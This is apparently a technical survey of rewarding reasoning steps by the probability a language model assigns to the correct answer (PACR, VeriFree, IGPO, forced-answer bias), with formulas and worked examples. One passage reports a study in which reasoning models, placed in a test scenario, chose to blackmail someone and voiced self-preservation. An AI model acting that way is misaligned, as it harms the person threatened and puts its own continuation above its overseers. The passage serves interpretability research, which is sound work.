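Each rollout yields only a 1 or a 0, so a precise estimate takes many rollouts. A trainer doesn't need to sample to get the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it answered now, because the model already computes a probability for every token it could write next.

PACR, the method of Yoon and colleagues, takes this reading after every step:

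1. Split the trace into steps. A new step starts at each line break and after each full stop that a space follows. Any fragment shorter than five tokens joins the step before it.
2. Take the prefix $s_k$, which ends after step $k$, and append an answer prompt $e$. PACR uses "So the final answer is", followed by the opening of the box in which models usually put final answers.
3. Feed in the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ of the correct answer and record the probability that the model gives to each.
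4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities.
5. Subtract the total for the previous prefix.

The fourth step gives the logarithm of the answer-now probability,

$$\log P_{\text{now}}(s_k) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid s_k, e, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}),$$

and the fifth gives the confidence gain of step $k$,

$$C_k = \log P_{\text{now}}(s_k) - \log P_{\text{now}}(s_{k-1}).$$

For the first step, the comparison is with the question alone.

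The trainer supplies the whole answer, so the model can process all the answer's tokens in one pass, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token. The product of the token probabilities is the chance that the model would write this answer when sampling at temperature 1 after the prompt.

In the divisibility problem, suppose the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits 33 into two 3s. After step 2, the model gives the first 3 a probability of 0.30 and the second a probability of 0.50, given the first. The probability of 33 is the product, 0.15, and its logarithm is −1.90. Before step 2, the probability was 0.05 and its logarithm was −3.00, so the gain is +1.10.

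The trainer should also score whatever closes the answer, such as the end of the box. Otherwise, if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, the probability measured for a correct answer of 3 would include the probability of 33, 37 and every other answer that starts with 3.

### Confidence gains on real traces

Yoon and colleagues made three observations about confidence gains, using traces from open models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They first sampled one trace per question and computed the share of steps with a positive gain. This share was larger for traces that ended correctly than for those that ended wrongly. Almost any sensible measure would show some difference, since even true value rises on traces that succeed and falls on traces that fail. Easy questions also supply more of the correct traces, so the comparison partly reflects question difficulty.

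They then looked only at traces with correct answers. GPT-5 rated the logic of each trace from 0 to 5, with instructions to judge the thinking and not the answer. They used these ratings to separate coherent traces from spurious ones, which reach the right answer through flawed or irrelevant steps. Coherent traces had a larger share of positive gains. This is stronger evidence because every trace in the comparison reaches the correct answer. However, coherent traces may still come more often from easy questions.

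Finally, they drew random pairs of steps from correct traces and asked GPT-5 which step in each pair was more critical. It chose the step with the larger gain significantly more often than chance. In one trace, the step that introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, has a gain of +4.83, which means it makes the correct answer about 125 times as probable. In a currency problem, the step that carries out the first of two divisions the model planned three steps earlier has a gain of +5.81.

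This agreement is less surprising given the judge's instructions, which are to find the step that moves the reasoning closer to the predicted answer or commits to it. That is close to a description of a large gain. The currency example also suggests that a large gain need not mark an insight. The plan determined how to solve the problem, but the gain the paper highlights came from doing the arithmetic.

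### Probability or log-probability

PACR subtracts log-probabilities, but a trainer could subtract the probabilities themselves. The choice changes which steps appear to matter. These are the gains for the divisibility problem, with the earlier invented figures:

| | Probability after the step | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in per-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
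| Step 1 | 0.05 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Step 2 | 0.15 | +0.10 | +1.10 | +0.16 |
| Step 3 | 0.75 | +0.60 | +1.61 | +0.48 |

Step 3 counts six times as much as step 2 if the trainer subtracts probabilities, but only about one and a half times as much with log-probabilities. (The last column uses a per-token average, which the discussion of answer length explains.)

A change in probability is the change in the model's success rate under forced termination. A change in log-probability depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a step that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.30 to the log-probability, as much as one that raises it from 0.1 to 1. The log-probability can therefore show early progress on a hard problem, when the probability itself has barely changed. But it also magnifies accidental changes, such as a 2.30 increase if different phrasing happens to raise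 the probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain probability of the correct answer as the reward. Its method, VeriFree, reads this probability once per trace, after the model has finished reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with the log-probability and several variants, also on finished traces.

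Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rewarding a model with the probability of the correct answer or with its log-probability produces similar success rates but very different probabilities for that answer. After training on the MATH competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got 43–44% of answers right with either reward when it always chose the most likely token. The average log-probability per token of the correct answer was −0.79 with the log-probability reward and −1.97 with the probability reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a probability reward barely distinguishes between giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it zero. A log-probability reward penalises a probability of zero heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

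### Averaging inside or outside the logarithm

The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters only when a trainer combines readings from several traces. Suppose that a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.98 after half of its finished traces for a question and 0.02 after the other half. The model's overall chance of success is the average, 0.50, and the logarithm of that is −0.69. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −1.97, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.14.

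The average of the log-probabilities is never higher than the logarithm of the average probability. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds because the logarithm curve bends downwards, so low probabilities pull the average down more than high ones raise it. The gap depends on how much the probabilities vary across traces. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is again 0.50, but the average logarithm now corresponds to a probability of 0.46.

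Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this gap by estimating the log-probability of the correct answer in two ways. The 1-sample estimate is the log of the probability after a single trace. The 32-sample estimate is the log of the average probability over 32 traces. Both estimates are per answer token.

| Model and training reward | 1 sample | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B on MATH, probability | −1.77 | −1.03 |
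| Qwen 3B on MATH, log-probability | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3B on MATH, probability | −1.97 | −1.32 |
| Llama 3B on MATH, log-probability | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3B on written proofs, log-probability | −1.1124 | −1.1124 |

With the probability reward, Qwen's 1-sample estimate corresponds to a per-token probability of 0.17 and its 32-sample estimate to 0.36, so its traces evidently differ a lot in how probable they make the correct answer. On written proofs, the two estimates agree to four decimal places because the model there had almost stopped reasoning and its traces could differ only a little. Even the 32-sample estimate is slightly too low on average, since 32 traces only approximate the average over all possible traces.

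The gap varies between models, questions and prefixes, so a trainer can't correct for it by adding a constant. Suppose two prefixes have the same success rate, but one leads either to a clear insight or to a dead end, while the other leads to continuations similar to one another in quality. Averaging log-probabilities over the continuations will rank the first prefix lower. To estimate a success rate, the trainer should average the probabilities and take the logarithm afterwards, if at all.

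### Long answers

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. Many methods therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens $L$. Raising $e$ to the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$\bar P(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\log P_{\text{now}}(s)\right).$$

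Dividing log-probability gains by $L$ shrinks every gain in a trace by the same factor, so it changes only how much one question counts relative to another. Measuring gains as changes in the geometric mean also changes how much the steps within a trace count relative to each other. In the last column of the table of gains, step 3 counts three times as much as step 2, compared with six times for plain probabilities. The geometric mean is also not a success rate. After step 2 it is 0.39, although the model would give the correct answer only 15% of the time.

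Some methods use the ordinary average of the token probabilities, which can be high even when one essential token is very unlikely. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token formula a probability of 0.99 each and the correct sign a probability of 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.89 and the geometric mean is 0.63, but the model would write the correct formula less than 1% of the time.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, use an ordinary average to score whatever final answer a solution contains. They therefore need no reference answer, but a confident wrong answer also scores highly. Their experiments do support scoring only the answer's tokens. Choosing by a 7-billion-parameter model's confidence in the final answer found the one correct solution out of ten 27.1% of the time. Choosing by the probability of the whole solution's text found it only 2.1% of the time,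 far below the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that irrelevant tokens outweigh the useful ones.

No choice of average solves the problem for free-form answers. Zhou and colleagues avoid it by training only on questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested much longer answers, including written proofs. Before training, the Llama model gave the reference proofs an average log-probability of about −1.29 per token. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-112}$, and no realistic improvement in reasoning would make the probability large enough to serve as a reward. Training with the probability reward left the per-token average almost unchanged.

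The log-probability reward raised the average to −1.11, but the traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9 and the result matched that of a model trained to write the proofs without reasoning, so the gain didn't come from better reasoning. Even before training, on both MATH and the proofs, longer traces for the same question tended to go with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer. The researchers don't have a full explanation, but one possibility is that reasoning text separates the answer from the question and makes the reference wording harder to predict.

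Wording is a basic problem for proofs, because a valid proof can take many forms and this method measures the probability of only the one in the dataset. That probability can rise because the model has adopted the reference proof's vocabulary, or fall because the model has found a different valid argument.

### Several correct wordings of one answer

Short answers have a milder version of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 8/5, which a model could also write as 1.6 or as a typeset fraction. A rule-based checker accepts all three forms, but the probability of one string leaves out the other two. That probability is therefore at most the chance of a correct answer, and it can be much lower.

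Scoring only one form of the correct answer can also create false gains and losses. Suppose a model that is ready to answer assigns probability 0.45 each to 8/5 and 1.6. It then writes "in decimal form", and the probabilities change to 0.05 and 0.85. The chance of a correct answer stays at 0.90, but a trainer who scores only 8/5 measures a drop of 0.40 in probability, or 2.20 in log-probability.

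The remedy is to list the equivalent answers and add their probabilities, which is valid because the model can write only one of them. To build such lists, Zhou and colleagues sampled many answers from a trained model and kept those that a checker accepted. Training with these lists gave slightly better results than training with single reference answers. The remaining error depends on how complete the list is.

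*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026), which trains agents to use a search engine, averages the log-probabilities of the valid answers instead of adding their probabilities. This lets an unlikely wording lower the result. If two valid one-token answers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001, the model answers correctly 90.1% of the time, but the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.03.

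### The wording of the answer prompt

The answer prompt interrupts the reasoning, and its wording affects the result. A model that has just written "let me check this" rarely states its final answer next, so the prompt puts it in a situation it rarely saw in training. Using the same prompt after every step removes any effect that is constant across prefixes, but not effects that depend on how a prefix ends. A prefix that ends with a completed calculation may fit the prompt better than one that ends with a question, even if the model has made equal progress in both.

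Some prompts also include a claim that may be false. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train search agents with IGPO, which places the correct answer after a fixed thought, "Now there's enough information to answer". Early in a search, that statement is often false, so the model must predict an answer in a context that contradicts its own earlier reasoning.

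The join between prompt and answer can also distort the measured probability. A tokeniser may split the same characters differently depending on what surrounds them, so pasting in a reference answer may create a token sequence that the model would never have written, with a misleadingly low probability. Zhou and colleagues found that the closing bracket of their answer tag caused this problem, so they cut the trace just before the bracket, where standard tokenisers always make a break. Training was unstable without this change.

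The model must also be able to follow the prompt. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding et al., 2026) compares ways to train search agents in a controlled setting and finds that IGPO did badly on a model with no instruction training. It attributes this to the model's weak ability to use its context, which would make its answer probabilities mostly noise. A trainer can test for this beforehand by checking whether the probability of the correct answer, read at the end of finished traces, separates correct traces from incorrect ones.

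### What the variance theorem covers

Reading the probability of the correct answer removes the noise of sampling an answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the training update, but their proof applies only to finished traces.

Suppose the model receives a question $x$, writes a complete reasoning trace $z$, and then samples an answer $y$. Ordinary training uses the outcome reward $R$, which is 1 only if $y$ equals the correct answer $y^*$. One sample gives this estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the model:

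$$G = R\,\left[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\right].$$

VeriFree replaces the reward with the probability of the correct answer after the finished trace:

$$G' = P_{\text{now}}(z)\,\left[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right].$$

Now hold $z$ fixed and average $G$ over all the answers the model might write. Every wrong answer contributes zero, and the correct one contributes its term with probability $P_{\text{now}}(z)$, so the average is exactly $G'$. The law of total variance then splits the variance of $G$ into two parts:

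$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\operatorname{Var}_y(G \mid z)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_z(G').$$

The part of $G$'s variance that comes from sampling the answer cannot be negative, so $G'$ has at most the variance of $G$. Statisticians call this kind of replacement of $G$ with $G'$ Rao-Blackwellisation. The proof assumes that only one string counts as correct.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction. Applying the same law to the reward shows what it depends on:

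$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[P_{\text{now}}(z)\,(1 - P_{\text{now}}(z))\right] + \operatorname{Var}_z\left(P_{\text{now}}(z)\right).$$

Here are two cases in which the model succeeds half the time overall. In each, the model assigns the correct answer one probability after half of the finished traces and a different probability after the other half.

| Probability after a finished trace | Total reward variance | From sampling the answer | From differences between traces | Share removed |
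|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.0196 | 0.2304 | 8% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 84% |

Reading the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling an answer removes most of the noise in the reward if the answer is still open after the reasoning ends. It removes little if the reasoning has practically settled the answer, because sampling then adds little noise. The share of noise removed from the gradient can differ from the share removed from the reward, because traces also differ in the size of their gradient terms.

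Ordinary reasoning models are probably closer to the first case, since their traces usually work out the answer before they end. The results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues fit this. A Qwen model trained on MATH with ordinary checked answers was right 55.9% of the time when it chose the most likely answer tokens and 55.4% when it sampled them. The same model trained with the log-probability reward scored 56.8% and 44.2%, respectively. Answers from the second version were less certain after the reasoning, so reading the probability would remove more noise there.

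The guarantee does not extend to a partial trace. Let $r$ be the reasoning that the model has yet to write after a prefix $s$. The value of the prefix is an average over that reasoning:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[P_{\text{now}}(s, r)\right].$$

A trainer can apply the theorem's logic by sampling the remaining reasoning $r$ to its end and then reading the correct answer's probability instead of sampling an answer. This estimate is unbiased and no noisier than an ordinary rollout, but the trainer still has to generate $r$. The answer-now reading $P_{\text{now}}(s)$ skips $r$ instead of averaging over it, so its lack of sampling noise doesn't make it a better estimate of $V^{\pi}(s)$.

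After step 2 of the divisibility problem, the reading is 0.35 below the value. Its squared error is about 0.12, close to the expected squared error of 0.125 for two rollouts, so three rollouts would estimate this value more accurately than a noise-free reading. The reading is more accurate for the gain from step 3, with an estimate of 0.60 compared to a true gain of 0.40. The squared error is 0.04, about the same as with 8 rollouts per prefix, because part of the bias cancels in the subtraction. This cancellation isn't guaranteed on other problems.

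### Sampling a short answer instead

A trainer can also append the answer prompt, let the model write a short answer, and check it. TACO does this when it takes probe answers partway through a trace. If the trainer samples several answers at temperature 1, the share that are correct estimates the success rate under forced termination, with the same variance formula as for rollouts. After step 2 of the divisibility problem, the true success rate under forced termination is 0.15, and an estimate from eight answers has a standard error of 0.13.

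Scoring sampled answers gives a noisy estimate of the same probability. When the answer has only one correct wording, its probability is exactly the expected score of a sampled answer, so Rao-Blackwellisation applies here. Reading the probability directly removes all the sampling noise, because the trainer has already fixed everything before the answer.

Sampling lets a checker accept every correct wording and requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it works poorly when the correct answer is rare. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, eight samples will all fail 99% of the time, whereas a direct reading could still detect a rise from 0.001 to 0.01. The two methods also stop being equivalent if the model can reason briefly before it answers, because it can then fill in some of the missing reasoning.

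### Changes in belief over several turns

The same reading can measure progress in tasks where a model gathers information over several turns. IGPO takes it after each turn of a search agent, which consists of some reasoning, a search query and the documents that come back. The reward for turn $t$ is the change in the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$r_t = \bar P(s_t) - \bar P(s_{t-1}).$$

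IGPO's formula defines this reward as a change in probability, and *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) describes it the same way. Liang and colleagues describe it as a change in log-probability, as do Zhao, Ding and colleagues. If the probability of a one-token answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward is 0.009 using probabilities and 2.30 using log-probabilities.

*CIGPO* (2026), a related method, summed the information gains in each of 3,972 agent trajectories. The average total was 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong answers in a valid format. According to the paper, higher gains may simply reflect easier questions. Trajectories that broke the required answer format still averaged 2.97. This would be expected if the trainer supplies the format when measuring the probability, because the result then doesn't depend on whether the model could produce a usable answer by itself.

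Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use log-probabilities in a method called ΔBelief-RL. They train models to play Twenty Questions, in which the player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each reply they append the words "Is the secret" and read the probability $b_t$ that the model gives to the secret word. The change in belief is

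$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1} = \log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}.$$

For a single trace, this has the same form as PACR's confidence gain. The training reward uses $\max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t, 0)$, so drops in belief are not penalized, and the intermediate beliefs no longer cancel when the rewards are summed, as they would with the true differences.

Auzina and colleagues checked the measure on games played by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The beliefs of two small Qwen models rose on average from turn to turn, and rose faster in successful games. They also had players draft eight questions per turn, simulated the reply to each, and kept the question with the largest change in belief. Success rates improved for all three models tested. However, this selection requires knowing the secret word and gives the player some information about it. If one of the eight questions happens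 to guess the word, that question will probably be chosen.

IG-Search compares each reading with a counterfactual at the same step instead of with the previous turn. For search step $t$, it computes

$$\text{IG}_t = \log \bar P(\text{real}_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \bar P(\text{random}_{t,j}).$$

The real context contains the documents the query returned and the model's summary of them. Each of the $N = 3$ random contexts replaces both with documents and a summary from another question in the same training batch. The difference isolates the contribution of the retrieved text, whereas a comparison between turns also includes the effect of the model's reasoning.

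The baseline uses random documents to keep the context's length and layout similar. Removing the documents seems simpler, but it shortens the context and shifts everything in it, which can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to content. Liang and colleagues found that with an empty baseline, training with the reward worked no better than training without it. Since $\text{IG}_t$ doesn't compare successive prefixes, its values don't cancel over a trace, and the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't cover them.

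A good query can still get a negative score. In one example, the model is asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and it can already answer correctly (1889) without searching. Its query returns a relevant page that mentions both 1887 and 1889. The average log-probability per token of the correct answer is −0.42 with this page and −0.18 with random documents, so the query scores the difference, −0.24. The score is negative because the relevant page introduces a competing date, while the random documents don't interfere with the model's recall.

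Liang and colleagues handle such cases by setting any score between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. They also multiply the remaining negative scores by 0.1, because full penalties taught the model to stop searching. The threshold removes the misleading score in the Eiffel Tower example, but it discards small gains from queries that helped.

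## Why answering now and reasoning on give different values

The answer-now probability has no sampling noise, but it leaves out all the reasoning that the model has yet to do. If a trainer uses it as an estimate of $V^{\pi}(s)$, its bias at a prefix is

$$B(s) = P_{\text{now}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

A constant bias would do no harm to step rewards, because it would cancel when the trainer subtracts one reading from the next. For a step $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$,

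$$P_{\text{now}}(s') - P_{\text{now}}(s) = A^{\pi}(s,a) + B(s') - B(s),$$

so the error in a step's credit is the change in bias across that step. Forced termination is in effect a different policy from $\pi$, and the gap between the two can change a lot within a single trace.

### One trace, two values

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100,000 contain at least one 7? Counting them directly is messy because a number can contain several 7s. It is easier to count the numbers without a 7 and subtract. Suppose a model takes this route, with these invented figures:

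| Prefix | $\pi$ continues | Must answer now | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| After step 1: plan to count the numbers without a 7 and subtract | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| After step 2: five digits, with nine choices for each | 0.92 | 0.10 | −0.82 |
| After step 3: 100,000 − 59,049 = 40,951 | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The plan raises the chance of eventual success from 0.40 to 0.80. It doesn't change the answer-now probability, because the model still can't work out $9^5$ and subtract it within the few tokens of an answer. The calculation in step 3 raises the answer-now probability from 0.10 to 0.95. It raises the chance of eventual success by only 0.04, because $\pi$ was already very likely to do the arithmetic correctly.

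A trainer who rewards changes in the answer-now probability therefore gives the plan no reward and the calculation a reward of 0.85. Switching to log-probabilities doesn't help, because the probability is 0.10 both before and after the plan. Both columns are accurate, but continued success rises when a good outcome becomes likely, while the answer-now probability rises when the answer itself becomes available.

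The bias can also be positive. Suppose a model recalls the right option in a multiple-choice question, then thinks of an exception that doesn't actually apply:

| Prefix | $\pi$ continues | Must answer now | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| After step 1: mentions a possible exception | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| After step 2: applies the exception | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 |

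Here the model would do better to answer immediately. Most of the drop in the answer-now probability comes at step 2, where the answer changes. More than half of the drop in the success rate from continued reasoning comes at step 1, because a model that brings up the exception usually goes on to apply it.

### The bias is the change still to come

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, derive exactly what this bias measures. They define the model's "commitment" as its chance of success if it stops now, and its "verdict" as its chance of success if it continues. These are $P_{\text{now}}$ and $V^{\pi}$, respectively, if the correct answer has only one wording.

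The drift at a prefix is the average change in the answer-now probability over the next step, when $\pi$ chooses that step:

$$b(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[P_{\text{now}}(s')\right] - P_{\text{now}}(s).$$

True value has no drift, because it is a martingale. The answer-now probability may have some, but at the end of the trace the current answer is the final answer, so both quantities equal the outcome. The expected outcome from $s$ is $V^{\pi}(s)$. The expected changes in $P_{\text{now}}$ between $s$ and the end must therefore add up to the difference between the two:

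$$V^{\pi}(s_t) - P_{\text{now}}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} b(s_k) \,\middle|\, s_t\right].$$

The bias is the negative of this sum. After step 2 of the counting problem, the answer-now probability is 0.82 too low because the rest of the reasoning will raise it by 0.82 on average. The bias is positive when further reasoning will lower this probability on average.

For the same reason, a model cannot decide when to stop from an accurate estimate of $V^{\pi}$ alone. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two traces that both have a value of 0.50. If the model answered immediately, it would be right 75% of the time on the first trace and 25% on the second. It should therefore stop on the first and keep reasoning on the second.

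The gap is large in real traces. Zhou and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 367 competition problems. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace, closed the copy's reasoning and asked for a boxed answer, while the original continued. After 512 tokens, 30% of the forced answers were correct. They then sampled eight new traces per problem, and 76% of these ended correctly within the limit of 4,096 tokens. The forced answers at 512 tokens therefore underestimated the success rate of continued reasoning by about 46 percentage points on average.

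Most of the rise in forced-answer accuracy came early. Between 512 and 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose by 21.5 points among the 358 traces still running at 1,024 tokens. The next two intervals added 11.0 and 6.7 points. After that, each interval added between 2 and 4 points until the last, where the change was close to zero.

It matters that these figures follow the same traces over time, because the set of unfinished traces changes. Accuracy among all unfinished traces fell from 56.7% at 2,048 tokens to 48.3% at 4,096, even though the traces that kept going improved by a total of 8.5 points. Easy problems finished early and left harder ones behind, which lowered the average by 16.8 points. Zhou and colleagues found the same two opposing effects in all six models they tested, although the improvement was too uncertain to confirm in their one run with a much longer limit. A graph of answer-now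 probability averaged over unfinished traces can therefore slope down, and look like negative drift, while the individual readings rise.

A model that has reached a correct answer early sometimes loses it by reasoning further. Zhou and colleagues took every trace that gave a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and sampled four new continuations from each of the 379 resulting prefixes. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the prefixes, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and the losses came mainly from a few problems. At the 12 prefixes whose original traces had ended wrongly, only 47.9% of new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

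The 3.6-point figure comes only from prefixes where the forced answer was already correct, so continuing to reason could only preserve or lose that answer. It is therefore not an average bias over whole traces. Over all prefixes, the gain from finding correct answers later is much larger, at least for maths problems and models of this size.

### Plans and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied forced answers and full rollouts to the same traces. To find problems whose outcome was uncertain, they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved 25–75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences each. A language model sorted the sentences by function, using categories such as planning, recalling facts, calculating and managing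 uncertainty, which includes backtracking.

Both of their measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For forced answers, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence, appended a prompt for the final answer and sampled 100 answers. They defined a sentence's importance as the divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

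Resampling compares 100 complete rollouts that keep the original sentence with 100 in which the model writes a new sentence at that position. The comparison includes only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, since a near-paraphrase reveals little about the original's effect. The sentence's importance is the divergence between the final answers with and without it. The analysis excludes the last part of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already agreed on the answer.

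Calculation sentences were the most important under forced answers, but under resampling, sentences about planning and managing uncertainty ranked highest, above calculations and recalled facts.

Bogdan and colleagues explain this by considering a trace in which the answer depends on a sentence that the model nearly always writes, but only late. Forced answers are inaccurate before that sentence, so they can't be used to measure how much the earlier sentences matter. They change sharply once the sentence appears, even if an earlier plan had already made it almost certain to appear. In the counting problem, the plan is step 1 and the calculation that the answer depends on is step 3.

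The result is good evidence for the explanation, but it isn't a clean measurement of the bias. It comes from only ten problems and one model. Whether the model continues is also not the only difference between the measures, because only the resampling measure compares a sentence with a replacement of different meaning. Finally, a KL divergence doesn't show whether the right answer became more or less likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that it can be large because probability has moved between two irrelevant answers, with no change in the chance of the right one.

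Du, Hoyle and colleagues measure advantage instead, using 50 rollouts per step on maths problems. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changes the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 0.1. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of steps in one set of traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They are also hard to recognise from the text. In one trace, two sentences begin by suggesting that the model may have made an error. One has no effect, while the other uncovers a sign error and raises the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

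Their ranking of step types agrees only partly with *Thought Anchors*. When Qwen3-1.7B answered without its extended thinking mode, uncertainty management and self-checking mattered most often in correct responses. With thinking mode on, calculations and uncertainty management ranked highest. This is consistent with the explanation, because a calculation has little effect on continued success only if the model would have got it right anyway. If $\pi$ got the arithmetic in the counting problem wrong half the time, step 3 would have a large advantage too.

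### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may write something equivalent a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) defines a sentence's resilience as the number of resamples needed before its idea stops reappearing. It then measures the sentence's effect using only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

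The researchers tested this on four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Under the ordinary resampling measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When the researchers required the removed sentence's idea to stay absent, planning sentences looked more important than the other types. Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four resamplings and had almost no effect on the decision.

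Ordinary resampling can therefore make a plan look unimportant because the model would have found it later anyway. The small advantage is correct for training, since writing the plan now barely changes the chance of success if $\pi$ nearly always finds it in the next paragraph. But the solution may still need the plan. In the counting problem, the plan's advantage of 0.40 reflects how often the model would otherwise miss it entirely.

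Macar and colleagues also compared ways of changing a trace. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

That difference is relevant to another experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They took 90 prefixes where the forced answer was correct and added a sentence that claimed an earlier mistake and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, only 32.2% of its answers were correct, down from 100%, and 64.4% repeated the wrong answer. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the added sentence.

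The experiment shows how much the two quantities can differ. It probably overstates how easily a model recovers from doubts it writes itself, since the model did not generate the inserted sentence. It also shows a risk in reading an answer right after a sentence that names one, because the model may copy that answer.

### When the answer is already settled

The two targets are close when further reasoning will not change the model's answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how often this happens. They made each model answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of it. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort, on 500 maths problems with numeric answers and 1,000 examples of each of the other tasks. The ranges below cover these six model settings.

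| Task | Traces whose answer never changes | Changes per trace | Changes per trace after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 | 0.0–0.4 |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 | 1.1–2.7 |

The smoothing ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences. This removes most of the answer changes in numeric problems, which means that the forced answer often switches briefly and then switches back. A step reward based on the forced answer would credit or penalise many steps for these temporary changes.

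The paper's headline result, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer in only 32% of cases, depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without smoothing, the same model changed its answer in 2% of tool choices and 81% of numeric problems. The figures for numeric problems may still be too low, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most likely single token, and two different numbers can begin with the same token.

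Answers often settled well before the reasoning ended. On three harder sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam and problems from the 2026 AIME maths competition, the models wrote 32–67% of their reasoning tokens after their answer last changed. But a trainer who reads the answer midway through a trace doesn't know whether it will change again.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut traces at different points, made the model choose one of four options, and checked whether that choice matched its final answer. They used MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

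Forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning on MMLU-Redux, but on GPQA-Diamond they started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also had another language model read the partial trace and report whether the trace had reached an answer. They then averaged the difference between the rates at which the two predictions improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux but 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, where the forced answers improved in step with the written reasoning. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, with averages of 0.334 and 0.185.

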